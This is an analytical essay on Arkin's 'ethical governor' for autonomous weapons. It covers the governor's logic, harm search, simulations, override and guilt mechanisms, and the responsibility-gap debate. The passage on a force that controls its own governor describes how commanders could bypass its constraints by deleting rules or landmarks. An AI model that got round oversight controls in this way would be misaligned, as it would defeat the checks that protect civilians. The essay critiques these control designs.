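A condition such as TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark is either true or false, but sensor readings are uncertain. The robot's perception system must therefore supply a pair (p, λ) for each object of interest, where p is a category, such as combatant or non-combatant, and λ measures the certainty of that classification. Before the mission, planners set a threshold τ for each category. If λ is below τ, the robot may not engage the target.

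Suppose the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and the system rates a person by the roadside as a combatant with certainty 0.90. The governor then blocks any shot at that person. Arkin and colleagues suggest that the robot could manoeuvre to raise its certainty, such as by approaching for a better view. Arkin expects a robot to have an advantage over a soldier here because it can accept more danger to itself while it checks.

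A module called the evidence generator produces statements from the proposed response, the perception data, the target information, the geographical limits of the mission, and any intelligence from outside the robot. It writes these statements to a shared store, known as a blackboard, which the rest of the governor reads. Typical statements are that the target is within a kill zone (an area where the mission orders allow attacks) or close to a medical facility.

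The blackboard does not record how certain a statement is. A target that barely passes the threshold produces the same entry, TargetDiscriminated, as one that passes easily, so the constraints treat them alike.

The governor recalculates the evidence each time the controller proposes a response. If a truck drives away from a hospital, the evidence in the next cycle no longer includes the statement that the truck is near a hospital, and the governor may then allow a shot that it blocked seconds earlier. The norms of the market governors at Bellaterra depended instead on the history of a conversation, so a buyer's acceptance at time 13 still counted at time 5,000.

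The design allows for either propositional logic, which combines true-or-false statements with words such as AND and NOT, or deontic logic. The prototype used propositional logic, with an interpreter written in the programming language Lisp. In their later paper, Arkin and colleagues argue that ordinary predicate logic is enough for the laws of war and rules of engagement because their requirements and prohibitions are clear, and that deontic logic would suit fields that need deeper reasoning, such as healthcare.

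### The order of the tests

Three conditions must hold before the governor considers a particular target. The robot must have authority to use lethal force, military necessity must exist, and someone must have assumed responsibility. As long as all three hold, the governor applies four tests in order:

1. The target must be sufficiently discriminated, which means that its certainty λ has reached the threshold.
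2. No active prohibition may be true.
3. At least one active obligation must be true.
4. The harm check must find a way of attacking that causes an acceptable level of collateral damage.

Let D mean that the target has passed the discrimination test and H that the attack has passed the harm check. If f₁ to fₘ are the conditions of the active prohibitions and o₁ to oₙ those of the active obligations, the governor passes the shot only if:

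D ∧ ¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₘ ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ H

In their 2009 paper, Arkin and colleagues use the word "satisfied" slightly awkwardly. They call the set of prohibitions satisfied when every condition in it is false, and the set of obligations satisfied when any condition in it is true.

If a prohibition blocks a shot at a previously identified target who has since surrendered or been wounded, the governor changes the person's status to non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If a prohibition blocks any other shot, the robot holds fire, reports, replans and continues its mission. If neither a prohibition nor an obligation applies, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.

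Under this formula, adding a prohibition can only make the robot fire less often, while adding an obligation can only make it fire more often. When both apply to a target, the robot may not fire, so an order to destroy every convoy does not override the protection of a hospital. But if an officer switches off a prohibition, nothing else in the formula replaces the protection it gave.

The 2009 paper does not explain how the interpreter treats a statement that is missing from the blackboard. Rule-based software commonly treats such statements as false. Under that convention, missing information could either prevent an attack or permit one. A robot that failed to recognise a convoy would find no obligation to attack it and would hold fire, but a robot that failed to notice a hospital would find no prohibition and might fire.

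The most unusual part of the design is that the robot may fire only if it has an obligation to do so, not merely permission. A soldier who meets an enemy supply truck on an empty road may lawfully destroy it or let it pass. If a robot's orders require it to attack tanks and convoys but do not mention single trucks, it must let the truck pass, even though nothing prohibits the attack. The design therefore removes the discretion a soldier has over whether to fire.

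The people who write the orders also make the decision to attack, at least in general terms. An obligation such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" covers every enemy convoy the robot comes across in its area. The commander who approved it may not learn that a particular convoy exists until the robot reports what it has done.

Even so, the governor does not enforce the obligation, because it acts only when the controller proposes a lethal response. If the controller overlooks a convoy and flies on, the robot has failed to carry out its orders, but the governor does nothing. García-Camino and colleagues used an obligation to narrow a buyer's choices to the payment message alone, whereas Arkin's obligations work more like permission that the robot needs before it may shoot.

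### The harm check

The last test determines whether the expected collateral damage is acceptable and, if it is, how the robot should attack. Arkin and colleagues base it on the principle of double intention from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. The older principle of double effect excuses unintended civilian deaths, even foreseeable ones. Double intention also requires the attacker to make a deliberate effort to minimize those deaths.

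In the prototype, each target has a military necessity from 1 to 5, which is simply its priority. A table with four levels of collateral damage (none, low, medium and high) then sets the most that each priority can justify:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Levels 3 and 4 have identical rows, so moving a target from one to the other changes nothing. At level 5 the table sets no limit, and only the separate prohibitions protect civilians. The paper gives no number of deaths or value of property that separates low damage from medium, or medium from high. Arkin and colleagues describe the values as purely hypothetical, and the table is not a statement of the legal test of proportionality.

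The software also needs to know what each weapon does. The prototype contains the following invented figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to non-combatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
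| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, has a non-combatant radius of about 610 metres, or 100 times the Hellfire's. Because area grows with the square of the radius, the bomb endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times as large.

Arkin and colleagues give the search procedure as pseudocode, an outline of a program in semi-ordinary language. It runs as follows:

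1. Select the weapon that is most effective against this target.
2. Go through the positions from which that weapon could be released to neutralise the target. Discard any that would break a prohibition, estimate the "carnage" from each of the others, and keep the position with the least.
3. If the carnage is acceptable for the target's military necessity, return this weapon and position.
4. Otherwise, move to a less effective weapon and search again. If no weapon remains, report failure, and the governor suppresses the attack.

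Carnage combines structural damage with casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly forces. The paper gives no weights for combining damage to buildings with civilian deaths.

Arkin and colleagues describe the search as maximising the likelihood of neutralising the target while minimising collateral damage. Those aims often conflict, since the weapon most likely to destroy a convoy here also has by far the widest blast. The pseudocode favours effectiveness. For each weapon it tests, it looks for the release position that would cause the least harm, but it stops at the first weapon whose harm falls below the ceiling. If the bomb would cause low damage and a missile would cause none, the program selects the bomb for a target at level 2 because it never tests the missile.

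A harm ceiling alone does not meet Article 57's duty to minimise incidental harm to civilians. Four missiles, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would have a 59 per cent chance between them if their results were independent (1 − 0.8⁴), and each would have a far smaller danger area than a bomb. They could therefore be a real alternative to a bomb with a 90 per cent chance, even if a single missile may not be. A better search would find the least harmful position for every weapon before choosing one, and a commander would have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for civilian safety.

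The pseudocode's acceptability test also uses the variable "Carnage", which at that point holds the value for the last position examined, though the designers presumably meant the lowest value. The pseudocode is less detailed than the software that ran, which may have handled both the test and the choice of weapon differently.

The 2009 outline of the main procedure left out part of the harm check. It went straight from "optimize proportionality" to "engage target", with no step for cases where the robot could not achieve proportionality. Only the accompanying text and the search procedure covered those cases. The version in Arkin and colleagues' later paper adds an explicit line that lets the robot attack only if it can achieve proportionality.

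### A funeral and a convoy

The designers tried the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated fixed-wing aircraft flew a set route carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its orders were to find and attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. One zone contained a cemetery, and the other a hospital and an apartment building. Planners had no reports of high-priority targets in the area, so they set the military necessity at 2.

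Of the active constraints, the relevant ones prohibited attacks outside the mission boundaries, on cultural property and on civilian hospitals. For the demonstration, the designers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, which gave the governor attacks to block. They expected a robot in actual service to have a more restrained controller.

In one run, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, a case that Arkin and colleagues later wrote was based loosely on a real event. The controller proposes an attack, and the evidence generator posts four statements: the target is in a kill zone, it is discriminated, it is a group of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. The landmark is the cemetery, which the designers had classed as one. Both parts of the cultural-property condition are therefore true, so the prohibition applies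 and the governor suppresses the attack without running the harm check. The deliberative system receives the reason and can pass it to the human commander.

The result depends on the location, because none of the prohibitions in the paper mentions funerals. If the same soldiers held the ceremony in an open field inside the kill zone, the cultural-property rule would not apply, and the governor would go on to the obligations and the harm check. Civilians among the mourners would then count as possible collateral damage, but only if the robot recognised them as civilians. The soldiers would also lose the cemetery's protection on the walk home, because the governor recalculates its evidence in each cycle.

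In the other run, the aircraft finds a convoy in the second kill zone. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. None of the prohibitions applies to the target itself. The obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does apply, so the governor moves on to the harm check.

The software searches through release positions for the GBU-12. It rejects positions where the area of structural damage would include the hospital, because damaging medical facilities is prohibited. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this priority. It then finds a position that leaves both buildings undamaged. The governor allows the attack from there, although no position avoids all civilian casualties and this one may kill the people in the taxi.

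The outcome here depends on the priority that someone assigned beforehand. At level 1, the table allows no collateral damage, so the governor would have rejected this position and searched for another weapon. At level 2, the table accepts a possible civilian death as low damage. Arkin and colleagues first describe the necessity as relatively low, at 2, but later call it moderate.

The attack also shows the weakness of stopping at the first acceptable weapon. According to the published weapon figures, the aircraft's Hellfire missiles endanger civilians within 20 feet and are much less likely than the bomb to destroy the convoy. If the taxi was more than 20 feet from the vehicles, a missile could have spared its occupants. Under the published procedure, the governor would not have examined the missiles because it had already found an acceptable use of the bomb.

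The GBU-12's radius of harm to non-combatants is four times its radius of structural damage. According to these figures, a hospital 1,000 feet from the impact would remain standing, but people in its grounds would still be in the danger area. Arkin and colleagues report that casualties at the chosen position remained low, but they give neither the distances nor the number of people present.

The two runs are evidence that the parts of the governor work together. The software turned a simulated scene into statements, applied the rules in the intended order, blocked a shot the designers wanted blocked, and moved an attack away from a hospital. This supports Arkin and colleagues' modest claim that the design is feasible. Two chosen examples cannot show how often the governor would fail across many different ones. The runs also did not test the hardest part of the task, identifying enemies, because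 the aircraft had already done this correctly when the governor began its work.

### Complete messages and uncertain perception

Like the market governors, Arkin's governor controls the only route from an agent to the outside world and keeps its rules in a form that people can change without rewriting the agent. Both kinds of governor also forbid actions by default. A trader in García-Camino and colleagues' market can send only messages for which somebody has drawn an arrow, and Arkin's robot can fire only at targets that its orders require it to attack.

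The market governor and the ethical governor differ most in the information they need. When the buyer BIGWire bids for 0 units at 18 euros, the bid is the whole action, and the market's software has a complete copy of it, so it can check the number of units against the rule and get the right answer every time. A command to release a bomb may be just as complete as data, but whether the attack is lawful depends on who is in the vehicles and who lives nearby, which the command does not include. The ethical governor has this problem with every shot, while a market governor has a comparable one only when a message contains a claim about the outside world, such as a report that a car has been delivered.

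A certainty threshold limits the resulting errors but does not remove them. Suppose the perception system's estimates are accurate, so that of every 100 people it rates as combatants with certainty 0.95, 95 are combatants. With a threshold of 0.95, the other five also pass the discrimination test, and the governor treats them as combatants. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would reduce the errors but also make the robot pass over more real targets. If the estimates are wrong, planners cannot tell what error rate they have accepted.

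Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate discrimination is "a major assumption" of their work. In their later paper, they add that it is beyond the state of the art in most situations, although they expect robots eventually to do better than people. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin lists discrimination among the "daunting problems" that remain, and in 2017 he wrote for UNODA that ethical autonomy on the battlefield was probably still a decade or two away.

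The uncertainty also makes the governor less useful as an independent check, since it relies largely on the same perception system as the controller. Arkin and colleagues partly address this by giving the governor access to the Global Information Grid, the US military's information network, which could provide reports from sources other than the robot's own sensors. Such a report might place a refugee column on the road where the robot has identified a convoy. The governor would then need a method for deciding between the two. In 2009 its designers had not chosen one and said only that it would probably be probabilistic.

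## Who answers when the governor is overridden or wrong

If the governor allows an attack on that road and the vehicles turn out to be carrying refugees, no court can try the robot. Arkin and colleagues hold that responsibility returns to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it, because they controlled the information the robot treated as true. In their architecture, a responsibility advisor requires people to accept named responsibilities before a mission and manages overrides, and an ethical adaptor takes weapons away from a robot that has caused more harm than it predicted.

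### Accepting a mission

An unlawful attack might happen because a person overrode the governor, or by accident because somebody wrote a constraint badly or applied it to the wrong situation. Arkin and colleagues therefore hold several people besides the operator responsible, including those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into a form the machine can use. They note that badly worded or badly explained rules of engagement have already led human soldiers to break the laws of war.

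The prototype advisor, which was only partly finished when they described it, takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training. A server standing in for the military's information network checks these details.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a library that a commander has already approved.
3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations to use force in plain English, one at a time, along with news reports of similar cases and the relevant law. The operator clicks to accept each obligation.
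4. The advisor displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts those too.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the conduct of the mission. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

Arkin and colleagues tested the prototype by having an experimenter play an inexperienced user on two missions based on real events. One was the cemetery funeral that American forces had declined to bomb in 2006. The advisor correctly showed the user an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other mission came from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew shot three men planting a bomb, killing two, and was then told to kill the wounded survivor. Here the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners.

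The test shows that the right text appeared on the screen, but a tired operator might click through without reading it. Arkin and colleagues were still running experiments on whether advised users follow the law more closely than unadvised ones, and their paper gives no results.

### Permitting a forbidden shot and stopping an allowed one

Arkin and colleagues draw on Walzer for overrides. He accepts that a commander may set aside the laws of war in an "imminent catastrophe" but must then bear the guilt. In their design, only a human may make that choice. The treaty rules on distinction, proportionality and surrender contain no exception for catastrophes, so an officer who overrides one of them breaks the law, unless the governor has misread the situation.

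Suppose an officer wants to attack the soldiers at the funeral after the governor has blocked the shot. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The advisor lists every prohibition that the attack would violate and explains why each one applies, with any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can ask to see the underlying law. If no obligation covers the target, the advisor warns of that as well.
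2. The operator acknowledges each violation and checks it off separately.
3. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, sends a separate coded authorisation. The two messages must arrive in the right order, and neither may come from the vehicle that carries the weapon.
4. The advisor logs the override and immediately notifies US military lawyers and international authorities.
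5. A final warning appears before the weapon fires, and the operator must confirm the shot again.

From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the people who gave the order, and they accept all responsibility for what it does.

Stopping an allowed shot is much easier than overriding a prohibition. One operator can do it instantly from the console, without a second person or a prior explanation, because a mistaken stop usually means losing a target, while a mistaken permission may kill civilians. Arkin and colleagues do not generally recommend overriding a prohibition. They suggest it might be wise to leave that option out, so the system could err only by not firing.

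Their logic for combining the two decisions is simpler than the procedure around it:

| Governor's ruling | Override | Can the weapon fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | No |
| Do not fire | On | Yes |
| Fire | Off | Yes |
| Fire | On | No |

This is an "exclusive or", so the weapon can fire when exactly one of the two inputs is true. The override therefore reverses the governor's current ruling, which the governor recalculates in every cycle. Suppose an operator uses the override as an emergency stop to block an allowed attack on a truck, and the truck then pulls up beside a hospital. The governor's ruling changes to "do not fire", but if the override is still on, it reverses that ruling and the weapon can fire.

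The table alone does not prevent this, though software that required a second authorisation at that moment would. It would be safer to use separate signals for the governor's permission (G), a two-person permission (P) and an emergency stop (S), and to let the weapon fire only when (G ∨ P) ∧ ¬S is true. The stop would then work regardless of the governor's next output.

### A guilt value that takes weapons away

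The ethical adaptor keeps a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt. It rises when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot's conduct, or when the robot's own assessment after an attack finds more damage than the governor predicted. For each type of damage i, the adaptor compares the actual amount dᵢ with the estimate d̂ᵢ, and adds guilt if the difference exceeds a tolerance tᵢ:

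dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

The amount it adds comes from a formula adapted from a psychological model of when people feel guilty:

Guilt = a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ − θ)

Each β measures one kind of harm, and each σ is the weight given to it. The factor a depends on the importance of the mission, τ is an adjustment from the operator, and θ is a threshold set for each robot beforehand. The demonstration used these weights:

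| Harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Structural damage beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

Every class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When the total passes a threshold, the adaptor switches off that class for the rest of the mission. The final rule is:

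IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_ethical = ∅

V_guilt, the running total, never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. Once P_ethical, the set of permitted lethal responses, is empty, the robot can still do reconnaissance but may not fire again until people have reviewed its conduct.

In the simulated demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The maximum guilt is 100, and the mission has medium importance, which sets a at 0.75. The helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then report two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor calculates:

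0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Each underestimate counts as one level, since the robot predicted no damage and caused a low level of it. The first term needs special handling because zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic.

The total passes the threshold for bombs, so the helicopter uses its missiles in the second kill zone. That attack also kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches the maximum, and the adaptor switches off all the weapons.

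Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the run shows only that the mechanism works as designed. Some consequences of the formula, however, do not depend on the exact weights. The first attack would have added 77 points on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance, so the robot may do more unexpected harm when its commanders value the mission more. Harm that the governor predicts does not trigger the adaptor. If the people in the taxi beside the convoy had died as expected, the total would have stayed the same. Unreported deaths do not count either. Without the ground forces' report, the bombing would have added 18.75 points, for the building alone.

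Arkin and colleagues state that the robot has no internal sense of guilt and that "guilt" refers only to the value of a variable. A guilty person recognises that an act was wrong and may confess or make amends. The adaptor works more like a fuse, and it cannot tell a reckless attack from a careful one that went wrong for unforeseeable reasons. Arkin writes in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that it is meant to make a repetition less likely, but in the demonstration civilians also died in the next attack.

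The name could also encourage people to blame the robot. In the survey for Arkin's Army project, 40 per cent of respondents already considered an autonomous robot significantly or very significantly responsible for its own lethal errors.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody can justly take the blame. Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). Put together, their arguments run:

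1. It is just to hold people answerable for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it.
2. A machine that learns or makes its own choices may act in ways that its makers and operators could not have predicted.
3. For some harms, therefore, neither the makers nor the commander had enough control.
4. The machine cannot answer for the harm itself, because it is not the kind of thing that can deserve punishment.
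5. Some harms will therefore have nobody who can justly answer for them.
6. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for a possible war crime.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such machines in war.

Matthias explained the gap to Reisener and Lehr in a 2012 German interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. However thoroughly a programmer tests a self-driving car, it may still cause an accident in a traffic situation that nobody foresaw. Blaming the programmer would then be like blaming a builder for a house that collapsed in an earthquake, even though the builder had followed every regulation.

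Matthias would let the law hold the car responsible for financial damage, as it already does with companies, and require insurance. This would be a useful fiction that doesn't make the car a person. Criminal guilt requires far more, and he doubts that machines will meet its conditions soon. An insurer could therefore compensate the refugees' families, but the fourth step would still hold for a war crime.

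Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, dispute the importance of the gap. They defend the use of some autonomous weapons and argue that the crucial moral question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, not who is responsible. This challenges the sixth step.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues instead that responsibility belongs to the whole system, including its human members, because machines inherit their goals from people and can only malfunction or make mistakes. This is a good reason not to blame the robot, but it does not settle which of those people should answer. In *Lethal Military Robots* (2018), Royakkers and Olsthoorn ask who should answer for violence that "would normally qualify as a war crime".

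### Does a signed acceptance close the gap?

Arkin and colleagues reject the claim that nobody has enough control. Their governor applies explicit rules that people can read, and they exclude opaque machine learning from the ethical components. An operator would have to review any changes made to the rules after a mission before the next one. They also quote Matthias's concession, in his 2004 paper, that people can always check and correct rules stored in symbolic form. The advisor records who accepted responsibility for using the robot under those rules. They admit that it would be naive to expect this to solve every problem, and add that courts often struggle to assign responsibility for war crimes by human soldiers.

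This is a fairly good answer to the argument when the failure lies in the rules. It is less convincing when the failure lies in perception, because engineers now usually train image classifiers on examples, and nobody can read such a classifier as a list of rules to find what will make it mistake a farmer for a fighter.

A signature also does not give the signer control over the outcome. Someone who signed a form accepting blame for tomorrow's weather could then be sued by flood victims, but would not be at fault for the flood. Such an arrangement can work for compensation, but a criminal court normally considers what the accused knew, intended or could have prevented, and a typed name changes none of that. Sparrow argues that punishing commanders for something they could not control would be unjust to the casualties as well as to the commanders.

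The commander does control whether to send the robot. Someone who deploys a machine knowing that it sometimes mistakes farmers for fighters has chosen to put farmers at risk, and can answer for that choice without having foreseen the particular mistake. The advisor's records would help by proving what the operator knew. But Arkin and colleagues require the advisor to explain only how the robot determines a target's status, not how often it gets this wrong, so an operator could read every screen carefully and still not know the risk.

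Once the mission begins, human control depends on having time to use the emergency stop. Matthias gives Reisener and Lehr the example of a robot that detects a muzzle flash and returns fire within a tenth of a second, too fast for any supervisor to judge the shot first. He concludes that human supervision of armed robots is only a diversion to reassure the public. That conclusion goes too far, since an operator may have several minutes to call off an attack on a convoy.

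Respondents to Arkin's survey also linked blame to control, blaming a robot's designer 31 per cent less when a soldier directly controlled the robot than when it acted autonomously. So the first step of the argument matches a common intuition, at least among people like the survey's respondents, who were mostly young and technically minded.

### Matthias's objections to the governor

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, calls the comparison between Arkin's governor and a steam-engine governor "dangerously misleading". The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but the owner of an armed robot may want to take a shot that the governor blocks. Matthias argues that this conflict makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

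Matthias also objects to treating ethics as the correction of deviations from a "reference ethical action". That description fits Watt's governor better than Arkin's, but his main concern is that such a device leaves no place for conscience and dissent. He told Reisener and Lehr that people in Nazi Germany saved lives by refusing orders, and that some soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens during the Arab Spring. Arkin and colleagues ask whether a robot may refuse an unethical order, and answer with an "unequivocal yes". Unlike a soldier, however, their robot cannot object to its own constraints and can refuse an order only on grounds that someone has already written into them.

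According to Matthias, the design also confuses laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview, he describes morality as a set of rules for deciding impartially, which would sometimes favour the enemy. An army has reason to write rules of engagement that avoid this. A robot could therefore obey every rule of engagement, and also act lawfully, without being moral.

Arkin could accept much of this, since his governor enforces a specified legal code and does not depend on a complete theory of morality. The objection is stronger against his terminology. "Ethical governor" and "P_ethical" suggest that any action that passes the constraints is ethical, when the software has established only that the action breaks no rule in the database.

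Matthias's remaining concern is democratic control. Officers draw up rules of engagement in secret, he told Reisener and Lehr, and neither the public nor the enemy can inspect the code that applies them. He wants independent third parties to design the moral software and the public to be able to examine it. With full publication, however, an enemy could learn exactly which places a robot would spare and gather its fighters there. Arkin's two databases could allow a compromise in which outside inspectors examine the permanent constraints from the laws of war while the force keeps its orders for each mission secret.

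Matthias also suggests in the interview that Army funding explains why Arkin reported success. This is a reason to want independent tests, but it does not identify a fault in the design. The Army was not especially eager for the research. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that his proposal, which won a $300,000 grant, had been "a hard sell", and the magazine doubted that the Defense Department would ever use the system.

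### A force that controls its own governor

The clash of interests is clearest in the cemetery example. Suppose a force's senior commanders have decided to kill the soldiers at the funeral, and the same force writes the robot's rules, maintains its databases and can override its governor.

They could use the override, but two people would have to authorise it, the advisor would show them the prohibition, and a record would go to lawyers and to authorities outside the force. They could instead switch off the cultural-property rule while planning the mission, or keep every rule and remove the cemetery from the list of cultural landmarks. After either change, the robot would fire without an override if the attack passed the harm check.

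Arkin and colleagues require two-person approval for overrides and for changes to the permanent database, but describe no such safeguard for the list of landmarks. Leaving overrides out of the design would make this worse, because the remaining ways around the rules are harder to notice. Commanders with enough technical help could also alter the governor's software. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) found in three experiments that it was "remarkably easy" to turn an ethical robot into an unethical one.

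The market governors at Bellaterra were better protected because the market's operator ran them and the traders could not edit them. An armed force owns both the robot and its governor. The governor can still be useful, so Matthias's word "impossible" is too strong here. A force consists of many people with different interests, and a governor could stop an angry operator from firing on a prisoner or make a commander hesitate to do something that would leave a record. Its protection fails when the people who control the rules agree to get around them.

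To restrain the commanders too, someone outside their chain of command would have to approve changes to the rules, maps and software, and keep a copy of each version. The advisor's planned notice to "International Authorities" is a small step towards this, but Arkin and colleagues do not name a body to receive it, and it covers only overrides. If the commanders had quietly removed the cemetery from the list, no notice would go out. The advisor's record would contain the typed name of an operator who had accepted the mission, perhaps without knowing the cemetery was there.

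## Turning legal terms into conditions a machine can check

A military that wants its robots to obey the law must first translate that law into conditions a governor can check. Lin and colleagues suggested that engineers need only program a robot to comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but they warned that this may be harder than it first appears, and Arkin's constraint on cultural property illustrates the difficulty.

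### A cathedral and a lorry full of paintings

Arkin and colleagues turned Article 53's protection of cultural property into a prohibition that applies when the following condition is true:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

The treaty rule depends on what the attacker is attacking. The formula depends on how far the target is from a landmark.

Suppose an enemy tank stops 100 metres from a cathedral, and the planners have defined "proximity" as 200 metres. A small missile could destroy the tank without damaging the cathedral. Firing it would not be an act of hostility against the cathedral, so Article 53 would not forbid the shot, but the governor would block it. A commander may have good reasons to order a buffer zone around a cathedral, but such an order is a rule of engagement. The record lists the constraint's origin as the laws of war, so the constraint would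 be stored in the permanent database instead of with the mission's orders.

The formula can also forbid too little. Suppose museum staff are driving paintings away from the front in an old army lorry, which the robot classifies as an enemy military truck. Article 53 protects important works of art wherever they are, but the formula's prohibition does not apply because there is no landmark near the road. If the mission orders require attacks on military trucks, the governor moves on to the harm check, which counts casualties and damage to buildings but not the loss of paintings.

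Engineers could fix the first error by testing whether the target itself is a protected building. For the second, they could add a condition such as TargetCarriesCulturalProperty, but a camera cannot show what is under a tarpaulin. Designers must therefore write the right condition and also find a sensor or other source of information to check whether it is true.

Arkin's prohibition applies when the robot has discriminated the target (D) and the target is near a landmark (L). The governor also tests for D separately, so together its tests require D ∧ ¬(D ∧ L), which is equivalent to D ∧ ¬L. Including D in the prohibition therefore makes no difference unless somebody bypasses the separate discrimination test. The prohibition then does not apply to an unidentified target beside a cathedral, because D is false.

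### What decides a person's status

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that engineers can write the principle of distinction as code. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he points out that Protocol I defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant. A computer could easily apply that definition if engineers had a usable test for "combatant". But most combatants have that status because they belong to an armed force, and membership is a fact about an organisation, for which a uniform is only evidence.

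When two uniformed armies fight, the evidence that a target is military is usually good. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a defence of autonomous weapons against their legal critics, argues that distinction in such wars often means recognising objects, such as a tank, a bunker or an enemy uniform. Distinction is much harder in civil wars and other conflicts where fighters wear ordinary clothes.

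A camera can detect a rifle carried by a farmer walking along the edge of his field, but the rifle alone does not make him a lawful target, because civilians in a lawless area may carry weapons for protection. He is a lawful target only if he belongs to a fighting force or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and the robot can't see whether he belongs to a fighting force. Article 44(3) requires fighters who cannot otherwise distinguish themselves to carry their arms openly during an engagement, but an engineer cannot infer from this rule that everyone with a visible weapon is a fighter.

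*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* recommends treating people without uniforms as civilians until they use violence, for example by aiming at friendly soldiers. A robot may be able to detect this kind of participation, since software can look for a weapon and where it points. The constraint is sensible and matches the presumption of civilian status in Article 50(1), but applying it still requires interpretation. A farmer might raise his rifle because an armed machine is coming towards him. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) uses the similar case of telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant to argue that distinction requires an understanding of intentions, which robots lack.

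The law protects fighters who intend to surrender, but Article 41 requires them to express that intention clearly, so the test is whether they perform a visible or audible act. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* lists recognised signals such as raising the hands after putting down a weapon, showing a white flag and, for an aircraft, waggling the wings. It also reports that some existing autonomous platforms can recognise such patterns.

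The robot must still see the whole signal and tell it apart from similar movements. A soldier who leans his rifle against a wall to eat lunch, for example, has not surrendered and remains a lawful target. People also improvise signals of surrender. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers raised makeshift white flags to an unarmed American drone that was observing the effects of a battleship's guns, according to Marchant, Allenby and colleagues in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. Sailors watching the drone's video could understand a bedsheet on a pole, but an autonomous drone would need a camera close enough to show the bedsheet and software that recognised it as a flag.

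A wound gives a soldier legal protection only if it has left him incapable of defending himself. A robot may see him crawling, but it cannot directly observe whether he can still defend himself. He may be crawling away from a fire or towards a grenade. The procedure in Arkin's governor avoids the question by treating a previously identified target as a non-combatant once he has been wounded. This protects more people than the law requires, possibly including a wounded man who is about to shoot.

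As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, the law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it expects more of infantry clearing a trench than of a pilot flying over it. By the same reasoning, it would expect more of a small drone hovering ten metres away than of a missile. But a force could then reduce its duties by buying worse cameras. Article 57 limits this because its duty to verify targets may require a better sensor. A safer constraint would allow the robot to attack only people who are clearly still able to fight.

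Under Article 51(3), a civilian loses his protection only while he takes a direct part in hostilities. The robot may therefore attack him while he plants a bomb at midnight, but not while he milks his cows the next morning. Some forms of participation are hard to see. A man with a mobile phone may be calling his sister or directing mortar fire. Lawyers also disagree about exactly when participation begins and ends, for instance whether it includes the walk home from an ambush.

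Arkin's governor is partly suited to this case because it re-evaluates the evidence whenever the controller proposes a shot. That helps only if the perception system also drops the label "combatant" in the morning. A regular soldier should keep the label, since he remains a lawful target even while asleep in barracks. The one label therefore covers two legal categories with different rules about when a person may be targeted, and engineers would have to separate them. They would also have to handle a man who turns out to be a full member of an armed group, since many lawyers would say he does not regain civilian protection every morning.

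### Why a high score is not a high probability

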